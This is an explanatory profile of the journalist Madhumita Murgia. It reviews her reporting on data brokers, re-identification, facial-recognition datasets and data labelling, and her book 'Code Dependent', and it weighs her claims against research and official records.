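# Madhumita Murgia: her career, her reporting on artificial intelligence and her book "Code Dependent"

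## From immunology to technology journalism, up to 2016

Madhumita Murgia is a Financial Times journalist who reports on artificial intelligence and how it affects people's lives. In November 2026 the newspaper promoted her from artificial intelligence editor to tech and AI news editor, a post overseeing its technology and AI coverage worldwide (Roush, 2026, *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*).

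Murgia grew up in Mumbai, studied biology at Oxford and then joined the Oxford team working on an AIDS vaccine, according to her literary agency, Pew Literary. *Madhumita Venkataramanan wins 2015 Evert Clark/Seth Payne Award* (2015), a prize announcement by the US Council for the Advancement of Science Writing (CASW), lists her Oxford degrees as a BA in biology and a master's in clinical immunology. It also mentions her work as a student, when she was a correspondent for the Singapore magazine India Se and an editor on The Oxford Student. From Oxford she went to New York University for a master's in science, health and environmental reporting.

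Murgia planned to cover science and health. In Patel and Murgia's *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI* (2024), a podcast interview, she recalled wanting to explain the kind of complex ideas she had studied, and then finding her first job at Wired in 2012, although she didn't love gadgets. The timing helped because an economy was forming around phone apps, and Uber and Airbnb were still tiny startups that a new reporter could write about.

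She interned at Wired's British edition and later became its associate editor. According to a speaker biography from the period, Advertising Week's *Madhumita Venkataramanan*, she ran the magazine's opening section, which covered science, technology, design and business, and wrote long features on data and medical technology. She also wrote for publications including Scientific American, New Scientist and Nature Medicine. This early work appeared under her earlier surname, as Madhumita Venkataramanan.

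### "My Identity For Sale"

A Wired feature published in the autumn of 2014 set the direction of much of her later work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Are decisions being made about me* (2014) drew attention to the feature on 6 October because Joss Wright, a researcher at the institute, had commented in it.

*My Identity For Sale* opens with Venkataramanan describing herself. She gives her age, income bracket and taste for Thai food, and says that she dislikes housework and will buy flights within a fortnight. She then explains that companies she had never heard of had compiled this description.

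Such portraits come from data brokers, companies that collect, combine and sell information about people who usually never deal with them directly. The information includes card purchases, phone locations, house prices and the electoral register. Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, had up to 1,500 data points on each of more than 750 million consumers, according to Murgia.

To find out what the trade knew about her, she went to Eyeota, a profiling firm with offices in Singapore, Berlin and Sydney. When she visited one of its partner websites, Eyeota could place a cookie in her browser. A cookie is a small file that lets a company recognise the same browser later. The firm then built up her profile from her browsing. It could attach up to a thousand attributes to a cookie, from sex and region to a liking for Star Wars memorabilia. Eyeota had labelled her as a woman aged 26 to 35 who worked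 in media or the internet industry, was interested in films and startups, and intended to buy flights in the next 14 days.

Eyeota then added data bought from Experian, the credit-rating agency. Experian's Mosaic database assigns people to one of 15 demographic groups and 66 lifestyle types according to their postcode. Experian said its sources included census and voter records but would not disclose the rest. In a 16-page description of Murgia's type, it predicted that people like her take taxis rather than buses home late at night, avoid DIY shops, spend heavily on restaurants and long-haul travel, and have friends mostly from university. Eyeota never learned her name but could sell the profile to the highest bidder.

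She called the portrait precise and accurate, but it is a poor source on her life and more useful as evidence of what brokers sell. Most of its colour comes from Mosaic, which describes the sort of people who live in a place. Experian tells the public that these are general predictions from the likely characteristics of an area, and that some will be wrong. If she recognised herself in 16 pages of them, that shows she resembles a statistical type, not that a company had watched her. One passage also fits badly with what else is known about her. In the portrait, her family takes holidays to India every year while she is growing up, but Pew Literary and CASW both say that she grew up in India.

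### Why a missing name protects so little

The trade relied on the legal category of pseudonymous data, which are records that carry no name but belong to one particular person, whom somebody can identify by adding other information. Venkataramanan wrote that firms could trade a postcode, an age and a gender because such facts are pseudonymous and therefore not personal. But the draft European regulation she quoted defines pseudonymous data as a kind of personal data. Her main point was that re-identification, or matching a nameless record with other data to work out whose it is, had become easy.

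The more facts a dataset holds about each person, the fewer people share the same combination. A phone that contacts a mast about every seven seconds produces more than 500 readings in an hour. Once a combination is unique, any second list that has names and some of the same facts will identify the person. Murgia's most uncomfortable example was a hospital patient known only by a code, a woman in her eighties with 257 hospital visits and five conditions diagnosed in one month of 2010. The article argued that the company holding the record could find the woman on the electoral register if it had her postcode. Wright told Murgia that the idea of making people anonymous by deleting their names had been obsolete in computer security for 15 years.

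Two numbers carry this part of the article, and they have fared very differently.

She reported in Wired that 87 per cent of Americans can be uniquely identified from their zip code, age and sex. Latanya Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, found that 87 per cent, or 216 million of 248 million people in the 1990 census, could be identified from zip code, gender and full date of birth. Age identifies far fewer people, because everyone born in the same year has roughly the same age. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and found that 63 per cent of people were unique when the full date of birth was used. With only the year of birth, 0.2 per cent were, so the figure in Wired was too high by a factor of several hundred. The typical American under 50 was one of about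 200 people with the same zip code, gender and birth year.

Even for full dates of birth, 87 per cent is probably too high. Golle got 61 per cent for the same 1990 population and could not say for certain why the figures differed, but suspected the coarseness of the old census tables. Sweeney's counting rule seems at least as good an explanation. For each zip code and age band, she worked out how many combinations of gender and date of birth were possible. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380. If a zip code had no more than 4,380 people in that age band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. But some people will share a combination by chance long before there are as many people as combinations. If *n* people fall at random into *N* combinations, Golle's formula implies that the expected share with a combination to themselves is (1 − 1/*N*)^(*n*−1). With 4,380 people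 and 4,380 combinations, that is about 37 per cent, whereas Sweeney's rule gives 100 per cent.

Murgia went on to argue that the figure must be far higher in Britain, where postcodes are longer. She gave no British measurement, but her reasoning holds up, because the risk depends on how many people share a code. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, told her in connection with a plan to release tax records that a postcode narrows the search to a few houses. Among so few people, age and sex may well be enough to identify someone. Her British readers therefore had more reason to worry than the American statistic, correctly stated, would suggest.

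The other number is better supported. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had studied 15 months of hourly phone locations for 1.5 million people in an unnamed European country. Their lead author, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, told her that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them, and that two were enough for about half. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested whether people would be harder to single out in a larger population. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, they estimated that four points would still single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove was 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five. The share also varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75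 per cent for phone users in Shenzhen.

The word "identify" can mislead here. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes the MIT result more exactly, as showing that four points are enough to distinguish most people from each other. To put a name to those points, somebody must already know four places where the person was, and when. An employer or a spouse often knows this, as does any company whose app logs its users' locations.

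### Does profiling take away choice?

Murgia then wrote that brokers had gone beyond describing people and begun linking data sets to predict what people would do next. This is a typical task for machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions. (In 2024 she said that she had been writing about AI for a decade, so she would have started at about the time of this article.) She argued that people's choices about what to see, buy and sign up for were now being settled in advance by companies they had never met, and that she was therefore giving up "my right to self-determination and free choice" without consent.

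Her best evidence comes from Capital One, which used a New York firm called x+1 to decide which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its website. The firm said it could work out personal details about a visitor, though not a name, within 200 milliseconds from the person's device, browser and location, together with postcode data and profiles bought from brokers. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal tested this with two volunteers. Carrie Isaac, a young mother with a middling income in a small town, saw some of the bank's least generous cards. Thomas Burney, a graduate and homeowner who had worked in management, saw a single card with no initial interest and no annual fee. Both assumed they were seeing every card the bank offered.

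This is a real harm, and their assumption is the important part, because a customer who does not know that a bank is showing only some of its offers has no reason to ask for the others. Still, the test involved two people and was run by another newspaper four years before her article, and Isaac could have gone to a different bank. Much of her other material is more about tracking people than about decisions that affect them. She described litter bins at Bank station in London that picked up the identifying numbers of passing phones, a chocolate shop that changed its display according to the passers-by it counted, and screens at Tesco whose cameras estimated a viewer's age and sex for advertisers. Her own profile adds little evidence of harm. She showed what data Eyeota held on her, but no price, offer or refusal that the data had changed.

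The evidence supports the claim that some companies were limiting what people could see without telling them, but not the broader claim that people were losing free choice. Earlier in the article, she makes a stronger complaint, that people can hardly ever see all the information companies have gathered about them. If so, they cannot correct it either, and Experian admitted that some of it is wrong.

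### A prize, the Telegraph and a talk

Murgia won the 2015 Evert Clark/Seth Payne Award, a $1,000 American prize for science journalists aged 30 or under, for three stories. They were "My Identity For Sale" and "Welcome to BrainGate", both in Wired, and "The Superpower Police Now Use to Tackle Crime", for the BBC. According to CASW, the judges praised her thorough reporting, fresh approaches to topics and memorable storytelling.

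She had left Wired by the time she collected the prize that October. In August 2015 she moved to the Telegraph in London to run its technology coverage. Some biographies give her title as tech editor, while the speaker page for Murgia's *How data brokers sell your identity* (2017) gives it as head of technology, but they appear to mean the same job. She held it until she joined the Financial Times in 2016.

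That speaker page belongs to a talk at TEDxExeter, where she told the data broker story again, this time under the name Madhumita Murgia. The transcript of the talk, *How data brokers sold my identity*, repeats the opening portrait almost word for word, including her age, although three years had passed. A few details changed. The walks along Upper Street in north London, which in Wired she had taken every day of the previous week, were now on Monday and Wednesday evenings at seven. She also corrected the three facts in Sweeney's finding to zip code, gender and date of birth.

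Murgia also told the story that made Sweeney's work famous. Massachusetts had released, without names, the health records of 135,000 state employees and their families, including those of the governor, William Weld. (Murgia mistakenly called him a former governor of Cambridge, where he lived.) Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and compared it with the health records. Six people on the list shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code. Sweeney mailed Weld his own medical records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* accepts the case but argues against treating Sweeney's work as an indictment of de-identification in general. The Weld data included full dates of birth, which a more careful release would have left out.

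Other additions were weaker. Murgia described talking with her husband in the car about a restaurant and then finding it already marked on Google Maps, and she mentioned this alongside other people's suspicions that their phones were listening to them. An earlier search would explain the marked restaurant just as well. She also told the audience that health insurance premiums had gone up after the National Health Service shared hospital records with actuaries, without naming an insurer or giving a figure.

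The advice came from her own failed experiment. After the Wired investigation, she had asked her council to make her voter record private, registered for services with a false age and gender, turned off targeted advertising and asked Facebook for everything it held on her. After a few weeks she decided this was pointless, because she was not going to give up her phone, maps or social media. She settled for smaller habits. She stopped signing up for loyalty and discount cards, and whenever she installed an app she switched off any permissions it did not need, such as access to her location. She hoped that people would in time demand control of their data, and mentioned a proposal that companies should pay for it, which would make hoarding it expensive. She later reused the data broker story to open her book *Code Dependent*.

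## Reporting on data and surveillance at the Financial Times, 2016 to early 2023

Murgia joined the Financial Times in London in 2016 as European technology correspondent, replacing Murad Ahmed. The paper was expanding its technology and media team, and InPublishing's *FT strengthens tech and media team* announced her appointment alongside those of a telecoms correspondent, a media correspondent and a Hong Kong-based correspondent in the new Asia technology post. Roush (2017), in *FT tech correspondent Murgia to join Washington Post*, wrote that she covered the biggest technology trends and innovations in Europe.

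She spent the summer of 2017 on the national staff of The Washington Post through a fellowship that brings one promising British journalist to the newsroom each year in memory of Laurence Stern, a former editor there. Pew Literary calls it the Stern-Bryan Fellowship and says the literary agent Felicity Bryan founded it with the newspaper.

Murgia published three investigations in 2019. The one about health websites dealt with advertising, as "My Identity For Sale" had done in Wired. The ones about face photographs and data labelling took her interest in personal data in a new direction, to what goes into AI systems. The health story appeared last, in November, so she was still reporting on the old subject after taking up the new one.

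### What health websites told advertisers

Murgia and her colleague Max Harlow investigated what happens to the information people type into medical websites. She discussed the results in the Financial Times podcast *How medical websites share our data*, and the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reprinted their article.

The reporters ran open-source software on 100 health sites popular in Britain, including WebMD, Babycentre and Bupa. One of the tools was WebXray, which Tim Libert, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had built to study online tracking. The reporters found that 79 per cent of the sites placed tracking cookies for outside companies without the consent that British law requires. Google's advertising arm, DoubleClick, appeared on 78 per cent of the sites and Amazon on 48 per cent.

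They then looked more closely at ten sites. They accepted cookies wherever a site asked, and excluded data sent to analytics companies to improve the site. Drugs.com sent the names of drugs people looked up to DoubleClick. WebMD's symptom checker sent Facebook the symptoms and the resulting diagnoses, including "drug overdose". BabyCentre sent information about menstruation and ovulation to Amazon's marketing business. Eight of the ten sites also sent an identifier for the visitor's browser, and Healthline, which was not among the eight, confirmed that it shared identifiers too. With an identifier, a company can add a search about abortion or heart disease to an existing profile.

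Google replied that it had marked these sites as sensitive and kept their data out of personalised advertising. It explained that it could receive such details if a publisher put a visitor's answer, such as the date of her last period, into the address of the next page, because a request for an advert may include that address. Google said its advertising systems would not be able to interpret the date. Amazon said it did not use information from publishers' websites to build advertising audiences, but would not confirm what it did with the fertility data. Facebook said that sites sending it health information were breaking its rules and that it was investigating them.

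The test can show data leaving a browser but not what the recipient does with it, so the findings do not contradict Google's denial. The article's warning that advertisers may prey on sick people rests on expert opinion and Libert's earlier research. The legal complaint is stronger because it does not depend on what happened to the data afterwards. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, companies need explicit consent to share health data with advertisers, and none of the sites had asked for it. The evidence is also much better than in the Wired feature, where Murgia could show what one firm believed about her, because the reporters could name the site, the information and the company that received it.

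ITPro's *ICO concerned by mass health data-sharing with advertisers* reported the response of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator. The regulator told the FT that the findings highlighted its existing concerns and that it would assess them before considering its next steps. It had already warned the online advertising industry in June and given it until December to clean up, so the investigation added evidence to a case already open. Facebook responded more directly by promising an inquiry.

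### Where the faces came from

In April 2019, Murgia published *Who's using your face?*, an investigation of facial recognition, in the FT's magazine. Facial recognition software identifies or verifies people by comparing images of their faces. Murgia asked where developers get the photographs they use to build it and who ends up using those photographs.

Facial recognition depends on machine learning. Developers give the software many pictures of people, labelled to show which ones are of the same person, and it gradually learns to tell a different person from the same person in different lighting or at a different angle. If every picture is a well-lit portrait, the software will do badly with someone who is looking down or half hidden by a scarf. Developers therefore want varied, unposed photographs, and hundreds of thousands of them.

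In the 1990s the US defence department paid military personnel to pose in studios. By 2007 researchers had realised that software built on studio portraits would fail in the real world, and the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of named faces from online news stories. It became the field's most widely used benchmark, a common test for comparing systems. Taking pictures from search engines, Flickr and YouTube then became the normal way to assemble a dataset.

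Much of the evidence came from Adam Harvey, an American researcher in Berlin who had collected more than 300 face datasets and found about 5,000 academic papers citing them. Harvey launched MegaPixels, a searchable database of this material, the week the article appeared. Max Harlow contributed reporting.

The article opens with Jillian York, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Harvey had found nearly a dozen images of her, dating from 2008 to 2015, in IJB-C, a dataset of 21,294 face images of 3,500 people. A contractor had compiled it for Iarpa, a US government body that funds research for the intelligence agencies. Some of York's images were stills from videos of her talks, and two were photographs a friend had taken at private gatherings. The FT confirmed that the dataset also included an Al-Jazeera journalist and at least three political activists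 from the Middle East, and none of the people named in the article had known they were in it.

The compilers relied on Creative Commons licences, which allow others to copy and reuse a picture. But a photographer can grant such a licence without asking the person in the photograph. Creative Commons had said in March 2019 that copyright was not a good tool for protecting privacy.

Other researchers had used cameras of their own. At the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, Terry Boult's team photographed about 1,700 students on 20 days in 2012 and 2013 with a long-range surveillance camera, without telling them. Boult told Murgia that state law did not require permission in a public place as long as he did not know who the students were. At Duke University, researchers filmed students with eight cameras and put up posters in the area. One of the researchers, Ergys Ristani, said that a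 review board had approved the work and that no student had asked to be left out, but Murgia noted that it was unclear from the footage whether students had seen the posters. A third dataset, Brainwash, came from a livestreaming camera in a San Francisco café of the same name.

Researchers gave her a serious argument for sharing such collections. Facebook and Google already had billions of their users' photographs, so without public datasets only they could build the best systems. Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who had built two of these datasets, worried more about those companies than about the government. This is a reason to share face data, but not to collect it without asking. Boult defended doing so on the grounds that people who know about a camera are no longer "wild". He may well be right, in which case asking for consent would make the systems somewhat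 less accurate, and the dispute is over whether avoiding that loss justifies secret filming.

It is less clear from the article where the faces ended up. Murgia and Harvey traced the datasets mainly through citations. Academics in 21 countries had cited the Iarpa series, and its users included SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells facial recognition to the police. An academic at China's National University of Defense Technology had worked on a project that used an earlier version to analyse crowds. A citation usually shows that researchers trained or tested something on a dataset, but not that this led to a product. Murgia was suitably careful in writing that the faces "may have contributed" to commercial products and surveillance technologies. She goes further in her opening, where she writes that York realised her face had helped to build systems the US government used to recognise suspects.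 IJB-C was a benchmark, so York's pictures may have been used to test such systems, not train them.

Even so, the article describes a different problem from the one in Wired. Data brokers use facts about a woman to sell things to her, while developers use her picture in a face dataset to build software that will recognise other people and that she may never encounter. York said she was shocked more by how companies and agencies were using the image than by the fact that they had it. Switching off permissions on a phone, as Murgia had advised in her TEDx talk, does not help with photographs that somebody else has already put online.

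### Microsoft withdraws its dataset

The April article included Adam Greenfield, a writer on technology and cities who had found himself in MS Celeb, a dataset that Microsoft had published in 2016. On 6 June Murgia reported that the company had taken the dataset down. Her article, *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (2019), reprinted in The Irish Times, gave the dataset's size as more than 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft had chosen the name to indicate public figures, but Harvey also found journalists in it, as well as Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a book on surveillance capitalism, and Julie Brill, a former US consumer protection official.

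It is unclear whether the reporting caused the deletion. According to Murgia, Microsoft removed the dataset days after the FT reported on how companies were using it. Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, made the same connection in Fortune but took it from the FT, so the article is not independent confirmation. Microsoft instead said that an employee who had since left had run the site, and that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought it more likely that the company's lawyers had worried about the GDPR's rules on biometric data. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem.

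The timing makes it likely that the FT's reporting and Harvey's research prompted Microsoft to act, whatever its lawyers' or managers' reasons. The evidence for such influence is weaker for the Duke and Brainwash datasets, which also disappeared after April. Stanford University, which had hosted Brainwash, said it had removed the dataset at the request of an author of a study that had used it. Duke did not reply to the FT. Harvey deserves much of the credit in any case, because he had uncovered all three datasets.

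The withdrawals also had a limited effect, because anyone who had downloaded MS Celeb still had it. Harvey said people were sharing copies on GitHub, Dropbox and Baidu Cloud, where Microsoft's licence terms no longer had any force.

### The people who label the data

Photographs are of little use for this kind of training until somebody has recorded what they show, a task called data labelling. A worker may draw a box around every pedestrian in driving footage, or mark whether a search result answers the question. The software then learns from thousands or millions of these examples. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) says that almost every AI system depends on them, whether it is meant to recognise faces, find faulty goods on an assembly line or flag harmful posts.

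In *AI's New Workforce*, Murgia (2019) reported that the data-labelling industry employed hundreds of thousands of people in lower-income countries. Many small companies had become part of the AI supply chain, preparing driving footage, photographs and search results for some of the world's largest corporations. Leila Janah, founder of the labelling company Samasource, told her that its workers usually came from informal settlements and rural villages. Janah presented the work as a well-paid job that taught computer skills and introduced people to AI.

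That was an employer's account, and later research gives reason to doubt it. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, did fieldwork at three East African centres of the same company, by then called Sama, and heard accounts of low wages and insecure work. Their study came four years after Murgia's report, so it cannot show what conditions were like in 2019, but it weakens the claim that a company set up to reduce poverty will treat its workers well while it competes for contracts. Murgia herself was more critical in *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms* (2024), an excerpt from her book. She described labelling companies competing to offer the lowest price and supplying labour for a few pennies per task.

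Pay has stayed low for at least some workers. AFP reported in 2025 on a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who worked for five labelling platforms and earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task. The business has grown. In 2019 FactorDaily's *How India's data labellers are powering the global AI race* cited a forecast that the market for preparing AI data would grow from about $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion by the end of 2023. AFP cited an estimate of $3.8 billion for labelling in 2024. The forecast and the estimate come from different consultancies and may not count the same things, so they are only a rough guide to the growth.

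Murgia's point about the supply chain has proved more accurate than Janah's about the jobs. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. By using contractors, a technology company can depend on labellers without employing them, and workers have to take complaints about pay to someone else. Murgia later portrayed individual labellers in *Code Dependent*.

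### Shortlistings

The Society of Editors' *National Press Awards Shortlist* for 2019 included Murgia among six candidates for Technology Journalist of the Year, three of them from the FT. She was also on the technology shortlist of the British Journalism Awards in 2020 and 2021 (Tobitt, *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, 2023). About 80 judges read more than 800 entries across all categories for the 2020 awards (Press Gazette, *British Journalism Awards 2020 shortlist*, 2020). Murgia remained European technology correspondent until the FT made her its first AI editor in February 2023.

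## "Code Dependent": the book, its argument and its reception, 2020 to 2024

Murgia had the idea for her first book in about 2020. She had covered AI for years and felt that something was missing from what she read about it and from her own articles. Journalists wrote about the software, the hardware and the people who made them, she recalled in Patel and Murgia, but hardly ever about how AI affected everyone else.

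Murgia told Hendrix (2024), in *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*, that the book took about two years, including some 16 months of writing. She began before ChatGPT existed and submitted the manuscript two months after it came out, according to Esquire Singapore's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024). Most of the book is therefore about older kinds of AI, which sort, score and recognise things. She wanted the last chapter to say something about generative AI, which produces text or images on request, that would still be true a year later, so she turned to science fiction and interviewed the writer Ted Chiang.

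Picador published *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* in Britain on 21 March 2024, and Henry Holt published it in the United States in June. After the data broker story, the book moves to Kenya, because Murgia wanted to start where AI systems do, with the people who label the data. The chapters, with titles such as "Your Livelihood", "Your Body" and "Your Freedom", progress from individuals to the nation, which the book covers through Chinese state surveillance. The book ends with a meeting of religious leaders, governments and technology companies at the Vatican.

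Eight is the best figure for the number of countries the book covers. Murgia used it in her written answers for the Women's Prize, and it matches the places that reviewers and interviewers mention: Kenya, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, India, Argentina, Britain, the United States and China. The Vatican would make nine. SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*, a speaker biography, gives nine, and Murgia said ten in the podcast. The publisher's page, Pan Macmillan's *Code Dependent*, gives no number.

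### Hiba's wages

Hiba, an Iraqi refugee in Bulgaria, labels images for Humans in the Loop, a company whose workers are mostly refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The Week's *Code Dependent* reports that she receives the equivalent of 60 cents an image and makes at least four euros an hour. That works out at about seven images an hour. She has trained her family to do the same work. The article puts their combined earnings at $600 to $1,200 a month and their spending at about $1,600. They make up some of the difference by helping to run a beauty salon. At roughly $4 an hour, the family would need 400 hours of labelling a month to cover its spending.

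In an interview with Helena Vieira of LSE Business Review, Murgia called the job uplifting because women who had fled wars could support their families from home. But she was troubled by how little Hiba could do when she disagreed with something. The company introduced shifts that stopped Hiba from working at night, when it suited her to work. The platform suspended her for a month for complaining directly to the client.

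A transcription agency could treat its freelancers the same way, so the problem is not unique to AI. Murgia answers that AI makes the gap between the top and bottom of the business unusually wide. She told Esquire Singapore that a labeller might earn $2.50 an hour working on technology for a Tesla, and compared this with the price of the car and Elon Musk's wealth. The comparison is striking but does not help decide what the labeller should earn, which Murgia leaves as a question for society.

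She found the same mixture in Nairobi. Nearly every labeller she met had come from manual work such as building, cleaning or selling chicken patties on the street, and some could now pay for their children's schooling. But their pay stayed near the local minimum wage, and often they did not know which company they worked for. In the book, Murgia adds that none of the dozens of workers she spoke to realised they were training systems that would replace them. She seems less sure of this in her interviews that June, when she expected demand for labelling to keep growing.

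### The Amsterdam lists

Diana, a single mother in Amsterdam, had two sons on lists of young people whom the city considered likely to commit serious crimes. Murgia has said that an algorithm using forms of machine learning produced the lists. Dutch records show a more complicated arrangement, with two city lists and a separate police tool.

In 2011, after a series of violent robberies, Amsterdam started the Top600, a list of people already known for "high impact" crimes such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. In 2016 the city added the Top400, for people aged 12 to 23 who had done less but whose behaviour worried the authorities. An official called a director coordinates what the police, schools and care services do about each person on a list.

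The lists don't require machine learning. According to *Person-centred approach*, an official description in the Algorithm Register, the police and other bodies send the city the names of people who meet particular criteria, and analysts check who meets enough of them. A boy might qualify for the younger group with one arrest for a high impact crime in the past five years and three warning signs from a list that includes truancy and involvement in domestic violence. Analysts and directors can reverse a selection.

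ProKid Plus, the police tool, did make predictions. It estimated the risk that someone would commit a violent or property crime, and the police had built it from records of 31,771 young people. *De predictieve validiteit van het vroegsignaleringsinstrument ProKid Plus* (Delsing and Scholte, 2016) tested how well it worked. The researcher Fieke Jansen went through more than 4,000 pages of released documents for PILP's *Top400* (2022). She found that the tool used the person's own police record, incidents at the home address and information about suspected accomplices, and that the city had used it to put 125 young people on the Top400.

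That happened once, in July 2016, according to the Dutch justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius. She was answering parliamentary questions from Leijten, Kwint and colleagues (2022), in *Vragen van de leden Leijten, Kwint en Van Nispen*. She said that everyone selected had also been arrested at least once as a suspect, that staff had checked each case by hand, and that ProKid Plus was not AI because it was not self-learning. Whether it was AI depends on the definition, since software that uses thousands of past cases to predict new ones is machine learning in a broad sense, even if it stays fixed once built. This applies only to the 2016 trial, because the city was otherwise adding up arrests and warning signs.

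Murgia tends to conflate the lists with the tool. ThePrint's "Neither artificial, nor intelligent" reports a talk in Delhi in which she said ProKid used missed classes, which were in fact one of the city's criteria. She also told Vieira that the second list was mostly siblings of boys on the first, but the minister told Leijten and colleagues that siblings went on a list only if they met the criteria themselves. The city did, however, have care services screen younger brothers and sisters. In 2025 it dropped the aim of keeping siblings out of crime, partly because people thought relatives would automatically join the list (NL Times, 2025).

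Her account of the harm itself is better supported. Jansen quotes directors who said that the police constantly asked one boy for his identity card and saw these young people as "the Top400" even when stopping them for a missing bicycle light. An internal briefing told staff not to mention ProKid or the likelihood of offending to the parents of children it had selected. Families could not appeal against a listing, because the city did not treat it as a formal decision. People could ask the city to erase their data, but by the end of 2022 nobody had won an objection to a refusal.

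Murgia said in Delhi that the lists led boys to commit more crimes, which is harder to establish. The Taipei Times (2021) reported on Damien Sardjoe, who was placed on the Top600 at 14 after arrests for two street robberies. His older brother was on the Top400 before committing any crime and later became involved in stealing scooters. Sardjoe called the label almost a self-fulfilling prophecy. The article doesn't name their mother, and the brothers may be the sons Murgia wrote about, so their story should not count as a second case. The authorities also chose these boys because they expected them to offend, and some would probably have done so without being listed. Only a comparison with similar boys who were left off could show whether the lists increased offending, and Jansen found no independent evaluation. The city's own claims of success have the same weakness, since serious crime was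 already falling before the Top600 began.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that prepared to sue, reported in EDRi's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) that Amsterdam had agreed to stop using street coaches to watch young people covertly and to limit what it shared with schools. The mayor refused a settlement, and the group decided that its case was too weak because of these changes and because the tool had been used only temporarily.

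### A courier and a doctor

Armin Samii, a computer scientist in Pittsburgh, was working as an Uber Eats courier when he discovered by accident that he was being underpaid. Couriers' pay is set by a formula that changes with demand and that they cannot inspect. Samii could not find a human at the company to show the mistake to. In 2020 he launched UberCheats, which used GPS coordinates from couriers' receipts to calculate the difference between the miles they had travelled and the miles Uber had counted, according to Data & Society's *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data*.

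Murgia told Vieira that nobody ever established whether the underpayment was deliberate. An ordinary programming error, with no AI involved, could also have produced the wrong distances. But the case shows what she means by a lack of accountability. Samii had the skills to check his pay and evidence that it was wrong, which most couriers would not have had, and he still did not get to talk to a person.

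The book's main example of AI doing good is the story of Ashita Singh, a doctor in rural Maharashtra, in western India. Her clinic serves about a million people, mostly from an indigenous community. Tuberculosis is treatable, but people there die of it because nobody has diagnosed them. Singh uses an app called Qure.ai, which looks for signs of the disease in chest X-rays, to find the patients who need care most urgently. Her feedback helped the developers improve it. BookPage reports that diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis then rose by 35 per cent in the region. This is encouraging, but the figure alone doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the app rather than other efforts to find patients, or how often the app is wrong.

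Even here, Murgia worried that human doctors might become a luxury while poorer patients made do with software. Singh's patients wanted to see her, and Murgia considered her a model of how to use AI, as an aid to someone who remains responsible.

The other hopeful medical case involves Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and machine learning researcher at Berkeley. Black patients in the United States often report more pain than doctors expect from their scans. Obermeyer trained a system on knee scans paired with the patients' own pain ratings, and it predicted Black patients' pain much better than doctors did. If he had trained it on doctors' judgements, it would probably have learned to underestimate this pain too.

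### Her argument about human agency

Murgia argues that careless use of AI weakens human agency, by which she means people's ability to make, understand and challenge the decisions that affect them. A system that makes statistical predictions will sometimes be wrong. People trust computers more than they should, so organisations that install such systems often make no arrangements for catching errors. The same mistake can then affect far more people than one bad official could. Those people are often poor, foreign or otherwise easy to ignore, and have little chance of getting it corrected. In her answers for the Women's Prize, Murgia compared this to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of hundreds of British sub-postmasters.

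Power is concentrating in a few companies. Governments increasingly run their services on computing rented from four or five large providers, and few others can afford to build the most advanced AI. Murgia borrows the term "data colonialism" from the academics Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who compare collecting data from poorer countries to the old extraction of cotton or oil. At the Vatican, a rabbi told her that religious leaders had made terrible mistakes because of power, and she thought technology companies risked doing the same.

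The book closes its argument with ten questions to ask about any AI system. Murgia modelled them on the DiVincenzo criteria, the conditions that a practical quantum computer must meet. She asks, among other things, what a fair wage for data labellers would be, who is in charge when a system decides on benefits or bail, whether people can appeal to a human, and whether a system meets the rules that would apply to any other device. She told Hendrix that if nobody can be sure a diagnostic tool is safe, there is little reason to release it. Taken literally, that standard would rule out much ordinary medicine. Her more practical rule is that the greater the effect on somebody's life, the more evidence an organisation should have before using AI.

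"What was hurting people was not the flaws in the technology necessarily," Murgia told The Week, but how humans had put it to use. The Amsterdam and Pittsburgh cases fit this well, but some of her others do not. In Argentina, the program an official wrote to help prevent teenage pregnancies was a useless failure, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Code Dependent* (2024), and better oversight would not have made it work. The British women whose faces appeared in fake pornography had the opposite problem, because the software did exactly what its users wanted. The same is true of the surveillance of Uyghurs in China, and an appeals process would not remedy harm that is intended.

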